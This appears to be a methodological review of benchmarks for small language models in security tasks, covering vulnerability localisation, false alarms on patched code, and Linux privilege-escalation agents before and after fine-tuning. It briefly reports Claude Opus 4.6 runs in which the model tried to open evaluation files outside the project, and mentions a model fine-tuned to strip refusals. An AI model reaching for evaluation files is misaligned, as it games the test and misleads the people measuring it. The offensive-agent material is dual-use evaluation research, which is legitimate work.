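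The published score is the average over all 500 tasks and three runs. An average of 0.22 could mean that a model got 22% of the tasks exactly right and the rest completely wrong, or that it got 44% of them half right.

### A baseline of 0.001

The technical report describes the scores of all three untrained Granite models as "near-zero". Its account of the training stages gives no numbers for them, but the model card, Cisco Foundation AI's *antares-350m*, gives 0.001 for the smallest, equal to about one half-right answer in 500 tasks.

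| Model | Untrained | After fine-tuning on examples | After reinforcement learning | Files submitted per task, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.135 | 1.3 → 4.2 |
| 1B | near zero | 0.188 | 0.209 | 1.6 → 3.0 |
| 3B | near zero | 0.198 | 0.223 | 2.7 → 1.8 |

The missing numbers hardly affect the gain in points, because the baseline is near zero and almost all of the final score is gain. The relative gain is useless here, because the 0.001 baseline is rounded and the 350M model could have improved anywhere from 90-fold to 270-fold.

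It is harder to tell what the models learned from training. Vijay and colleagues write that the untrained models could call tools but produced degenerate output once they had to work through a series of commands. The baseline is therefore almost no evidence of what Granite knew about security. Results on another task, finding the files to change for a reported bug, show how much a harness can hide a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 of 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 100 in one harness, and 79.94 in a different harness on a related set of bugs.

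Much of the gain in the smallest model came from learning to read terminal output. The team trained one version with the ordinary method and another with an added objective that helped the model represent command results. The ordinary version scored 0.021 and the other scored 0.108. The added objective has no security content and was the only reported difference between them. Its effect was smaller in the 3B model, where the score rose from 0.164 to 0.198. The report doesn't include a control trained only on the code-search records, which would have separated terminal skill from security knowledge.

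A general test of tool use supports this view. On tasks that need several tool calls in a row, the 350M model's score rose from 2.5% to 24.6% and the 1B model's from 16.9% to 40.8%. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 0% on the same tasks, so it would probably do badly on Cisco's benchmark too, despite its security training.

It is also unclear which Granite model scored 0.001. The model card lists the base checkpoint as the starting model, but the technical report links to the instruction-tuned version.

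The reinforcement learning stage has a more useful baseline, because the models could already complete the task before it began. The 350M model gained 0.027, but its precision fell from 0.149 to 0.136 while its recall rose from 0.101 to 0.178. It had learned to submit more files, which has some value for an analyst who will check them all. The 3B model submitted fewer files and became more precise. Other developers can now also start from a working model. In *WardenSight-1B*, emiluzelac fine-tuned Antares-1B further for WordPress plugins, with a baseline well above zero.

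### Larger models and their cost

Vijay and colleagues ran the other models in the same harness, with the same 15 commands.

| System | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | not published | 0.229 |
| Antares-3B | 3B | 0.223 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | not published | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | 1B | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753B | 0.186 |
| Antares-350M | 350M | 0.135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 0.101 |
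| Semgrep (conventional code scanner) | – | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 0.070 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 0.043 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4B | 0.034 |

Antares-3B and GPT-5.5 are tied within the margin of error, which is at most about 0.04 in either direction for 500 tasks and an average near 0.22. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported Cisco's claim that the Antares family performs similarly to GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The claim is fair for the 3B model, which Cisco kept for internal use, and roughly fair for the 1B model, which it released. The other released model, with 350 million parameters, is clearly behind both.

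The cost difference is much larger. Antares-3B completed all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one rented H100 graphics card, for less than a dollar. GLM-5.2 took 50 minutes and cost $12.50 through a hosting service, and GPT-5.5 took five hours and cost $141. That is under 0.2 cents per task for Antares-3B, 2.5 cents for GLM-5.2 and 28 cents for GPT-5.5. The Antares figure assumes the card runs 16 tasks at once. A single task takes almost half a minute, mostly to run commands, so a company that scans one project a day would pay for an idle card the rest of the time.

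The shared harness makes the comparison consistent but favours Antares, which was trained in nearly the same one. When the team ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own coding tool, without a limit on commands, it scored 0.284 at a cost of $1,658. In 12 of those runs the model tried to open evaluation files outside the project, and the team discarded and repeated them. The harness also affects Antares's results. An automatically improved prompt with a budget of 25 commands raised the 3B model's score from 0.223 to 0.235.

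Scores also depended heavily on project size. Antares-1B scored 0.843 on the 20 tasks with projects under 100 kilobytes, where 15 commands are enough to look at most of the relevant files. All the models did much worse on the 223 tasks with projects over 10 megabytes. According to AgentPedia's *Cisco Antares vulnerability localization guide* (2026), Cisco reports that 32 outside models all failed the same 192 of the 500 tasks.

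### Isolated code from the Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model, and described several old flaws that the model had found. The main example was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the function that contained this flaw. Fort told them that the function handled data from the network and which value an outsider could control. All eight found the overflow in a single reply, without tools. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, also correctly calculated how much room was left in the block of memory.

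Fort describes this model by its 3.6 billion active parameters, the number it uses for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters in total, all of which have to be in memory, so it is over both the 10B and 16B limits that researchers use for small models, though it fits on one consumer graphics card. It is more than five times the size of the largest Antares model and more than 50 times the size of the smallest.

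The second flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was harder. It involves numbers that wrap around when they get too large. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, worked out the complete error. Fort gave a C to GPT-OSS-20b and an F to Qwen3 32B, which had called the code robust. The best model depended on the flaw, and Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model.

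The result spread quickly, mostly in its simplest form. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that many sceptics of Mythos cited it, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus.

### False alarms on corrected code

The first version of Fort's test contained no repaired code, so a model that called every function vulnerable would have passed. After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the vulnerable and repaired functions through the models, three times each, and added the results on 9 April.

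| Model | Flagged the flawed code | Flagged the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The six models detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code (67%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 84%). The uncertainty is greater than this interval indicates because these are repeated runs. A seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, has only one run on the corrected code, which was also a false alarm and brings the total to 13 of 19.

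A simple measure of whether a model can tell the two versions apart is

detection rate − false-alarm rate

The score is 0 for a model that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses. GPT-OSS-120b gets 100 points. GPT-OSS-20b gets 0 despite its perfect detection. The usual false argument was that a number could be negative and slip past the new check, but the number's type rules out negative values.

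False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. In a project with 1,000 functions and one flaw, a model with these rates would find the flaw but also flag about 666 sound functions. The corrected function is an unusually hard case because it differs from the flawed one by only a small check, so the false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower. But even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false alarms alongside the one real flaw.

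Fort had also tested a short Java program that looks open to database injection but discards the dangerous input before using it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly called it safe and GPT-OSS-120b did not, the reverse of their order on the other safe snippet. The program comes from a well-known public exercise, so some models may have seen it in training.

### Whole files instead of single functions

Semgrep, whose code scanner was in Cisco's comparison, repeated the test on 17 April but gave the models less help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the prompt only asked for the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the single function. Each model had eight attempts. The table shows how many of those attempts gave the FreeBSD function as the main finding.

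| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The total rose from 2 of 32 to 31 of 32. (Semgrep also tested DeepSeek R1, but its summary and list of runs disagree about the single-function results.) Part of the rise is automatic, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name the wrong one. If we count only answers that also explained a mechanism, the total rises from 2 to 22, which is still a very large effect given that the models and the flaw stayed the same. None of these models is small, so the effect isn't limited to weak models.

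The main objection to Fort's first test is that whoever picks out the function already knows where the flaw is, so the model's score includes that help. One commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort made much the same point in the original article, describing the results as an upper bound for a fully automatic search.

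The choice of flaw also helped. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) put models directly in the right file for several of the publicised flaws. The FreeBSD flaw could be found in a few attempts, but the OpenBSD flaw and others in Linux and the video software FFmpeg remained hard to find. Tests on isolated functions also leave out flaws that arise only from how several functions call each other. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* tries to fill this gap with 879 published vulnerabilities.

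### Scanning every file

The argument for using small models is that a program can narrow the search for them. If it is practical to run the model on every file, the flaw's location doesn't have to be known in advance. Fort built such a scanner in *System Over Model*. One call to the model writes a short security briefing on a file, a second looks for flaws, and several further rounds try to reject false findings. The prompts contain worked examples of common memory errors, so the model still gets a hint about the type of flaw, though not about its location.

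Three open models went through both of Fort's tests on the FreeBSD flaw:

| Model | Function with hints: flawed / corrected code flagged | Scanner on whole file: flawed / corrected code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 / 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 / 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 / 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 / 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 / 1 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b went from useless to fairly good without any training, and Qwen3 32B got worse. Three runs are too few to trust either change, but a false-alarm rate clearly depends on both the model and its prompt. The second rate is also lenient, because it counts only false alarms about this flaw and leaves out any others in the same file.

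Fort then ran the scanner over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code with GPT-5.4-nano, a small hosted OpenAI model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some of these were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and agreed to fix it. This is better evidence than the rediscovery of a published flaw, because nobody had told the system what to find. Fort doesn't report how many of the hundreds of findings were false.

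*System Over Model, Tested*, an independent test by clearbluejar, ran the scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two models sized for a single consumer graphics card. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 final findings, one of which was a real defect, and GPT-OSS-20b produced 21. Neither model reported the famous flaw, but this was partly bad luck. In repeated runs on the right file, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's checking rounds kept it in 11 of 14 tries. A baseline based only on the first scan would have been zero for both models on this flaw.

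The false alarms were harder to eliminate. clearbluejar added a step that asked the model whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, which cut Gemma's list from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. When clearbluejar added the famous flaw to the list by hand, the step kept it all five times. clearbluejar doesn't report whether the one real defect from the original 30 survived.

The replies support a limited version of the first reading, that small untuned models can recognise a common memory error when a system gives them the right code. GPT-OSS-20b can't have been recalling the published FreeBSD flaw, because OpenAI released the model in 2025, before the flaw became public. The second reading is right about the search. GPT-OSS-20b scored only 0.070 on Cisco's benchmark, where it had to find the files itself. The flaws and the scoring also differ, so we can't attribute the gap to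 the search alone. Still, a team that took "eight out of eight" as its baseline would badly overestimate how well the model does on a whole project.

Neither number is much use for measuring the effect of fine-tuning. The detection rate is already 100%, so it can't rise, and the score of 0.001 mostly reflects the model's inability to operate the tools. Scores on Fort's corrected code leave room for improvement, but, as on PrimeVul, a tuned model could raise its score simply by changing how often it answers "safe".

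### Antares on corrected code

Cisco's benchmark includes a second phase that uses the repaired version of each project, where the right answer is that there is no flaw. Vijay and colleagues didn't run this phase, and AgentPedia found no results from it for the released models, so the false-alarm rate of Antares is unknown.

There is some reason to expect a high false-positive rate on repaired projects. Every project in the reinforcement learning data contained a flaw, and the reward discouraged the models from stopping too early. After this training, Antares-1B submitted no files in only 0.6% of the benchmark's tasks, down from 3.0%. Nearly always submitting files helps when every project has a flaw, but if the model behaves the same way on repaired projects, it will name files in nearly all of them.

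The untrained models could score well in this phase by failing to submit files. A model that submits nothing raises no false alarms, so if the harness counts a missing submission as "no flaw", untrained Granite would score close to 100%, and training would appear to make it worse. For both the untrained and the trained model, the second-phase score can only be interpreted alongside the first-phase score.

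## Untrained small models on a twelve-scenario Linux test

Untrained Granite's score of 0.001 on Cisco's benchmark was mostly due to its trouble with the terminal. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna measured how much a better harness can raise such a low baseline. In their test, an agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and has to gain administrator rights. In a plain harness, small models solved at most one of the 12 machines. Without further training, better prompting and memory raised this to two, and adding a hint about each machine raised it to eight for the best small models.

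### One weakness per machine

Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) built the test in *LLMs as Hackers* and published it for others to use. It covers privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited access to a computer gains more. The results below come from the paper's 2025 revision.

Each scenario is a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with one planted weakness. On six machines, the administrator's password or login key is weak, reused or easy to find. On three, ordinary users can run certain programs with too many rights. Two machines have an insecure scheduled job, and one gives the user too much control over containers, which are isolated environments for running software.

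In each round, the harness gives the model its goal and a record of earlier commands and their output. The model replies with either a command to run or a user name and password to try. The harness carries out the action and checks whether the model now has administrator rights. The attempt ends when the model gets those rights or the rounds run out. Because the harness checks the machine itself, the model can't pass by claiming success. After each attempt, the harness destroys the machine and builds a new one for the next.

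Happe and colleagues put only one weakness on each machine because practice machines from security contests usually have several. An agent that breaks into such a machine may have used any of its weaknesses, so its success is poor evidence that it can exploit a particular kind. With only 12 machines, each one changes an agent's score by 8.3 percentage points. The test also can't show whether an agent would raise false alarms on a secure machine, because every machine has a weakness. The published Antares results have the same limitation.

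### The first results

Happe and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo and the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3. They allowed 60 rounds per machine and limited the models' working memory to about 8,000 tokens in most runs. Without hints, Llama 3 8B used all 60 rounds on each of the 12 machines, 720 in total, so its baseline is one failed attempt per machine.

In a second condition, the model also got one hint per machine, such as "root might be reusing a password" (root is the Linux administrator account). For comparison, a professional penetration tester with seven years of experience spent about five minutes on each machine, with internet access and any tools they liked. The tester then got hints for the machines they had failed.

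| | Solved without hints | Solved with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a running summary | 8 | 10 |
| Human tester | 9 | 11 |

Of the two conventional attack tools, one solved one machine and the other solved two. One of the human tester's nine successes was partly luck, because they recognised a password from an earlier machine.

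Happe and colleagues concluded that untuned small models such as Llama 3 8B were not feasible for penetration testing. Their result of 0 out of 12 supports this for the model and harness they used, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0% to 24%.

In the failed attempts, only 30% of Llama 3 8B's replies were valid actions. In 61% of rounds the model used at least one action that the harness didn't offer, often by inventing a new name for the command action. Happe and colleagues added a workaround that recognised what the model probably meant, raising the share of usable replies to 62%. That is about 37 usable rounds per machine, so formatting can't explain all the failures. Just over half of all rounds included a file search. Many of these searches nearly repeated earlier ones, and the model didn't follow up the useful results.

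The study also had evidence that the harness affected scores. In the last model row of the table, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote a summary of its findings after every command and used it instead of the full record. This doubled its unaided score from four machines to eight. The same change didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B, and the reported results for Llama 3 8B don't include it.

### Six kinds of failure

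Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, returned to the problem with newer models. They read the records of earlier attempts by Llama 3 8B and GPT-4-Turbo and new ones by Llama 3.1 8B, and sorted the small models' failures into six kinds:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Complex commands | Writes long chains of commands that are invalid or return nothing |
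| Invented actions | Calls actions that the harness doesn't offer |
| No structure | Tries things at random instead of examining the machine first |
| Repetition | Spends most rounds on the same few commands |
| Ignored output | Carries on searching after the answer has appeared on screen |
| Missing knowledge | Can't use a weakness, even when asked about it directly |

Only the last failure is clearly a lack of security knowledge. The others could lower scores on any long terminal task. Probst and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred, so it's unclear how much each one lowered the baseline. The list also comes from Llama models, and other small models may fail differently.

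In *LLMs as Hackers*, Llama 3 8B scored 0% without hints and 17% with them. Probst and colleagues cite that paper for an earlier small-model success rate of 8% to 16%, but that range is for conventional tools, and they later report the Llama scores themselves. Their own rerun of the plain harness is a better baseline. Each of their three small models solved one of the 12 machines, or 8%.

### Five changes to the harness

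Probst and colleagues then changed the harness in five ways:

- Chain of thought: the model lists the most important facts and reasons about them before choosing a command.
- Retrieval: the harness looks up relevant passages in two public reference works on Linux weaknesses.
- Checklist: the prompt lists common places to look, with no instructions for exploiting what turns up there.
- Shorter history: the record keeps every earlier command but only the latest output.
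- Analysis: after each command, the model writes a short assessment of the output, which goes into the next prompt.

The retrieved passages reach the model only through the analysis step, so retrieval does nothing without it.

Each model had three attempts per machine, with up to 40 rounds per attempt, and a machine counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The "hints" columns again show results with one hint per machine.

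| Model | Plain harness | Hints only | Five changes only | Hints and five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | not tested | not tested |

Of the three small models, only Qwen2.5 7B is a standard release. The Llama 3.1 8B is a version that a third party fine-tuned to remove refusals, used because the original refused some requests. WhiteRabbitNeo was already fine-tuned for security work. Neither was trained on this test, so the table still shows what the harness can do with a model's parameters fixed.

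The abstract reports a rise from 8% to 67% for small models, but that figure combines the effects of the new harness and the hints. In runs with hints, the harness raised Llama 3.1 8B from 17% to 67% and Qwen2.5 7B from 8% to 67%. Without hints, it raised both from 8% to 17%, or one more machine each. Qwen2.5 7B solved two new machines but failed the one it had solved before, so even that small gain could be luck.

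The claim that small models matched GPT-4o has a similar limit, because the small models had hints and all five changes, while GPT-4o had only the hints. With the changes but no hints, GPT-4o mini solved five machines, up from one. The changes therefore helped this stronger model much more than they helped the small models when none had hints. Probst and colleagues conclude that the low baseline reflects a poor harness and not a limit of small models, but their results without hints support this only weakly.

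Scoring the best of three attempts also raises the numbers. If a model has a chance p of solving a machine in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1/3 chance of solving a machine on each attempt has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. A team that runs its tuned model once per machine and compares it with a best-of-three baseline would underestimate the gain from tuning.

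The amount of computation per round also differs across the columns. The analysis step adds a second model call to each round, so a 40-round limit allows about twice as much computation as in the plain harness.

### What each change added

To measure the five changes separately, Probst and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with hints under all 24 combinations that differ in effect. With none of the changes, the model solved two machines. The researchers also recorded in how many of the three attempts it solved each machine. These counts give a success rate per attempt, which the headline percentages don't show.

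| Change | Machines solved at least once | Successful attempts out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 2 | 5 |
| Chain of thought | 5 | 8 |
| Shorter history | 6 | 9 |
| Analysis | 6 | 15 |
| Analysis, chain of thought and retrieval | 8 | fewer than 18 |

Shorter history and analysis each solved six machines, but analysis succeeded in 15 attempts and shorter history in nine. These counts support the authors' view that analysis was the most useful change better than the percentages they report. With chain of thought and retrieval added to analysis, the model solved two more machines but had at most two more successful attempts. The model with all five changes also solved eight machines, so the checklist and shorter history did not raise the best score.

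Analysis and chain of thought give the model a chance to read its results, and shorter history keeps old output out of its limited memory. None of the three adds security knowledge. The checklist does, but adding it alone left the score at two machines. It omitted searches for passwords in files, which several of the machines require. The hints may have made the rest of the checklist redundant, because they already indicated what kind of weakness to look for.

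All of this comes from one model, and the combinations' results often differ by a single machine. Probst and colleagues also tested the solutions on the same 12 machines where they had found the failures, with no separate set for checking the improved harness, so some of its gain may be specific to this test.

### Finding the weakness or using it

Probst and colleagues conclude that the main remaining constraint is finding the weakness rather than exploiting it. Probst (2025) had already reported in *Enhancing Linux privilege escalation attack capabilities of local LLM agents*, the diploma thesis behind the paper, that open models severely lacked the ability to find weaknesses without hints.

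With all five harness changes in place, a hint about where to look raised Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from two solved machines each to eight, so both could evidently exploit six more weaknesses than they could find. Without hints, no model solved any of the three machines that leak credentials through a settings file, a command history or a login key. Probst and colleagues add that no model searched files for passwords unless it had a hint, although GPT-4o, without a hint, solved one machine whose password was in a text file.

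Discovery looks like the main constraint only after the harness has fixed the models' trouble acting on what they see. With the plain harness, hints helped Llama 3.1 8B with one machine and Qwen2.5 7B with none. Qwen2.5 7B often found the part of the system named in the hint but didn't turn that into a useful command. Probst and colleagues report that small models located the weakness on seven of the 12 machines and then ignored it or failed to exploit it. They count recognising that a finding is useful as part of discovery. If it were counted as part of exploitation, the same records could suggest that exploitation was the bigger problem.

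The value of the hints also depends on who would supply them in practice. Probst and colleagues argue that scanning tools produce comparable information. Happe and colleagues had tested a similar approach, in which a language model turned a scanning tool's output into three suggestions. GPT-4-Turbo solved four machines without help, five with these suggestions and eight with the written hints. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved two, three and six, respectively. The written hints were always about the real weakness, while a scanner also reports many harmless things. The 67% is therefore best read as the score of a small model working with someone who already suspects the right area.

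A correct hint can still mislead a model. One hint mentioned "bad" programs, and Llama 3.1 8B took this as a warning not to use them, although it had correctly identified the weakness. Another mentioned a periodic backup script, and every model searched for a file called "backup". A baseline measured with hints therefore depends on their wording, so a team that rewrites the hints between two measurements can't attribute the difference to training.

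### A stronger baseline for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on successful attempts can teach a model to use the right action names, read its output and stop repeating itself. A better harness can bring some of these improvements without training, as it did for Gemma 4 E4B on contest challenges.

The harness can change whether security training appears to help a model. With hints in the plain harness, the security-tuned WhiteRabbitNeo solved three of the twelve machines and Qwen2.5 7B solved one, so the training seems to raise the score by 17 points. With hints and all five changes, WhiteRabbitNeo solved five and Qwen2.5 7B solved eight, so the training seems to lower it by 25 points. The comparison is rough because WhiteRabbitNeo started from the coding version of Qwen2.5 7B and often timed out. A proper test would run one model before and after training in both harnesses.

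Harness effects of this kind occur outside security too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. In security, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tested ordinary coding agents built on large models on 104 penetration-testing tasks in *Baselines Before Architecture*, and the agents solved a large share. They recommend testing a plain agent with the same model before crediting a more elaborate design.

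Results from a plain agent are often harder to interpret for small models. *LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe, 2026) notes that the harness matters less for the newest strong models. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) cites earlier work on attacks across several machines to argue that small models still benefit from a more structured harness. In a plain harness, a frontier model may therefore perform close to its best, while a small model may perform far below it.

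Training is also only one of several ways to use computing power on a model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares training a 32B model on its own successful attempts with four alternatives: more attempts, more rounds, prompts that the model revises after a failure, and an improved workflow. With eight hours on one H100 graphics card, such methods raised the score on a set of contest challenges by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A 32B model is too large to count as small, but the comparison is a useful model for testing small ones because every method gets the same amount of computing power.

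Probst and colleagues' results on the Linux test give two rough thresholds for judging fine-tuning. Better prompting and memory raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 50 points when it had hints, so if fine-tuning a model of similar size gains 40 points over a plain baseline, a better harness might have achieved the same. Without hints, the same changes added about eight points, so a much larger gain from fine-tuning would be hard to explain as making up for a poor harness.

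These thresholds apply to models from 2024, and newer ones start higher. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on the same 12 machines with a newer harness before training it into PrivEsc-LLM 4B. The untrained model succeeded in 41% of attempts without hints, though it is half the size of the Llama model that failed on every machine in the original study.

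## A four-billion-parameter model before and after training on the Linux test

Normann and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on the 12 Linux machines at three stages of training. The released model gained administrator rights within 20 rounds in 49 of 120 runs (40.8%). It succeeded in 95 runs (79.2%) after supervised fine-tuning and in 112 (93.3%) after reinforcement learning. The team named the final version PrivEsc-LLM 4B.

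The 52.5-point rise is too large to be luck, and the team took unusual care to keep the test out of the training data. But the gain ranged from 48 to 67 points when the team later tried other prompts, and the trained model did badly on the one kind of weakness that the team deliberately left out of training.

### The protocol

Each model attempted each machine ten times, always in a fresh container. The published score is the share of runs that succeeded, whereas Probst and colleagues reported the best result of three runs.

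A run could last up to 60 rounds, and the harness recorded the round in which the model succeeded, so one set of runs gives the success rate for any limit up to 60. Normann and colleagues looked at success rates within 5, 20 and 60 rounds and used 20 for their main comparison.

The ranking of two models can depend on how many rounds they are allowed. Within five rounds, PrivEsc-LLM 4B succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%. Within 20 rounds, Claude succeeded in all 120 runs and PrivEsc-LLM 4B in 112 (93.3%). Raising the limit to 60 rounds gave PrivEsc-LLM 4B only one more success.

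The gain from training also depends on the round limit, because the untrained model benefits more from extra rounds. When the team later repeated the test with 240 runs per model, the untrained model's score rose from 42.1% at 20 rounds to 47.5% at 60, while the trained model's stayed at 90.0%, so the gain shrank from 47.9 points to 42.5. The main comparison uses a limit of 20 rounds, the same limit used in reinforcement learning.

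The model can issue several commands in one reply, so the amount of work in a round varies. One successful run of the trained model began with nine commands at once. In a failed run of 60 rounds, the model tried to start containers more than 1,000 times and tested 384 logins. A limit on rounds therefore favours models that send many commands together.

In other respects, this is a clean before-and-after comparison. Unlike with MiST, training started from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint that served as the baseline. All three stages used the same prompt, tools and temperature. The harness also sent a reminder when a model replied without using a tool, so a single badly formed reply did not end a run.

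### The gain from each stage

The team fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on recordings of a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning through generated practice machines. The team then had the fine-tuned model practise on such machines and rewarded it for gaining administrator rights, with a small bonus for using less computing time and a small penalty for tool calls that the harness could not execute.

| Stage | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% interval if runs were independent | Gain over baseline |
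|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49 of 120 | 40.8% | 32% to 50% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 95 of 120 | 79.2% | 71% to 85% | 38.3 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 112 of 120 | 93.3% | 87% to 97% | 52.5 points |

Supervised fine-tuning supplied almost three quarters of the gain. To check that this stage's result didn't depend on a lucky training run, the team repeated it with three random seeds. The three versions averaged 76.1% on separate practice machines, with a spread of 0.8 points.

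The final model nearly reached the maximum score on this test, solving 11 of the 12 machines in all ten runs and the twelfth in two. It did slightly worse in a later repeat with the same prompt, failing 24 of 240 runs. If each machine had 20 runs, the twelfth accounts for at most 20 of those failures, so at least four came from machines the model had solved every time before.

### Why 120 runs are not 120 independent trials

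The Wilson interval for 49 successes in 120 runs is 32% to 50%. It assumes the runs are independent, but they come in 12 groups of ten, each group on a single machine.

Let pᵢ be the model's true success rate on machine i, and p the average over all the machines. The formula's estimate of uncertainty depends on p(1 − p), which has two components:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

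The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reflects luck between runs on the same machine, and extra runs reduce its effect. The variance of the pᵢ reflects how much the machines differ in difficulty, and only extra machines reduce its effect.

A model that always beat five machines and never beat the other seven would score 50 out of 120, almost the same as Qwen3 4B. Another 120 runs on the same machines would give exactly 50 again, so the Wilson interval would be much too wide for predicting that result. It would also be much too narrow for predicting results on other machines, because the evidence is really that the model beat five of 12 machines, which gives an interval of 19% to 68%.

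Real agents can come close to this extreme. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on a small coding model that attempted the same 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. It solved 10 of the tasks in all eight attempts and never solved 83. The binomial formula, which treats the runs as independent, gives a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points for a session's score. The standard deviation calculated from the variation within tasks is only 1.01 points.

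For forecasts about new tasks, a common correction reduces the number of runs to an effective number:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. ρ is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all runs of a task have the same result. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office-work agents, measured ρ at 0.48 in a pilot. If the Linux test had the same correlation, its 120 runs would be equivalent to 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.48), or about 23 independent runs. The interval around the untrained model's 40.8% would then run from 23% to 61%.

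The correlation on the Linux machines may well be different, so this interval is only a rough guide. The idea of sampling "new machines" also applies only loosely here, since Happe and colleagues chose the 12 scenarios by hand rather than at random from all Linux weaknesses.

Statisticians have standard methods for such data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlated results on related questions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates a pass rate for each task from repeated attempts, then averages over the tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), with five runs on each of 15 tasks, treats the task as the unit of analysis and calculates an interval for the difference between two models on the same tasks. Because it has so few tasks, it describes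 its intervals as approximate and applies them only to those tasks, and the same caution applies to 12 machines.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint security test by the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and Australia, which ran two open models on contest challenges and command-line tasks. They varied settings such as temperature and analysed the results with a hierarchical model, which estimates effects at several levels at once, such as the task and the single run.

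The main result of Normann and colleagues still holds. The untrained model succeeded 49 times, so it could have succeeded in all ten attempts on at most four machines. The trained model did so on 11 machines, so it must have improved on at least seven. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning clearly made the model better at these 12 machines. The evidence is less strong for other kinds of weakness. If we count the trained model as solving 11 machines out of 12, the interval is 65% to 99%, much wider than the 87% to 97% in the table.

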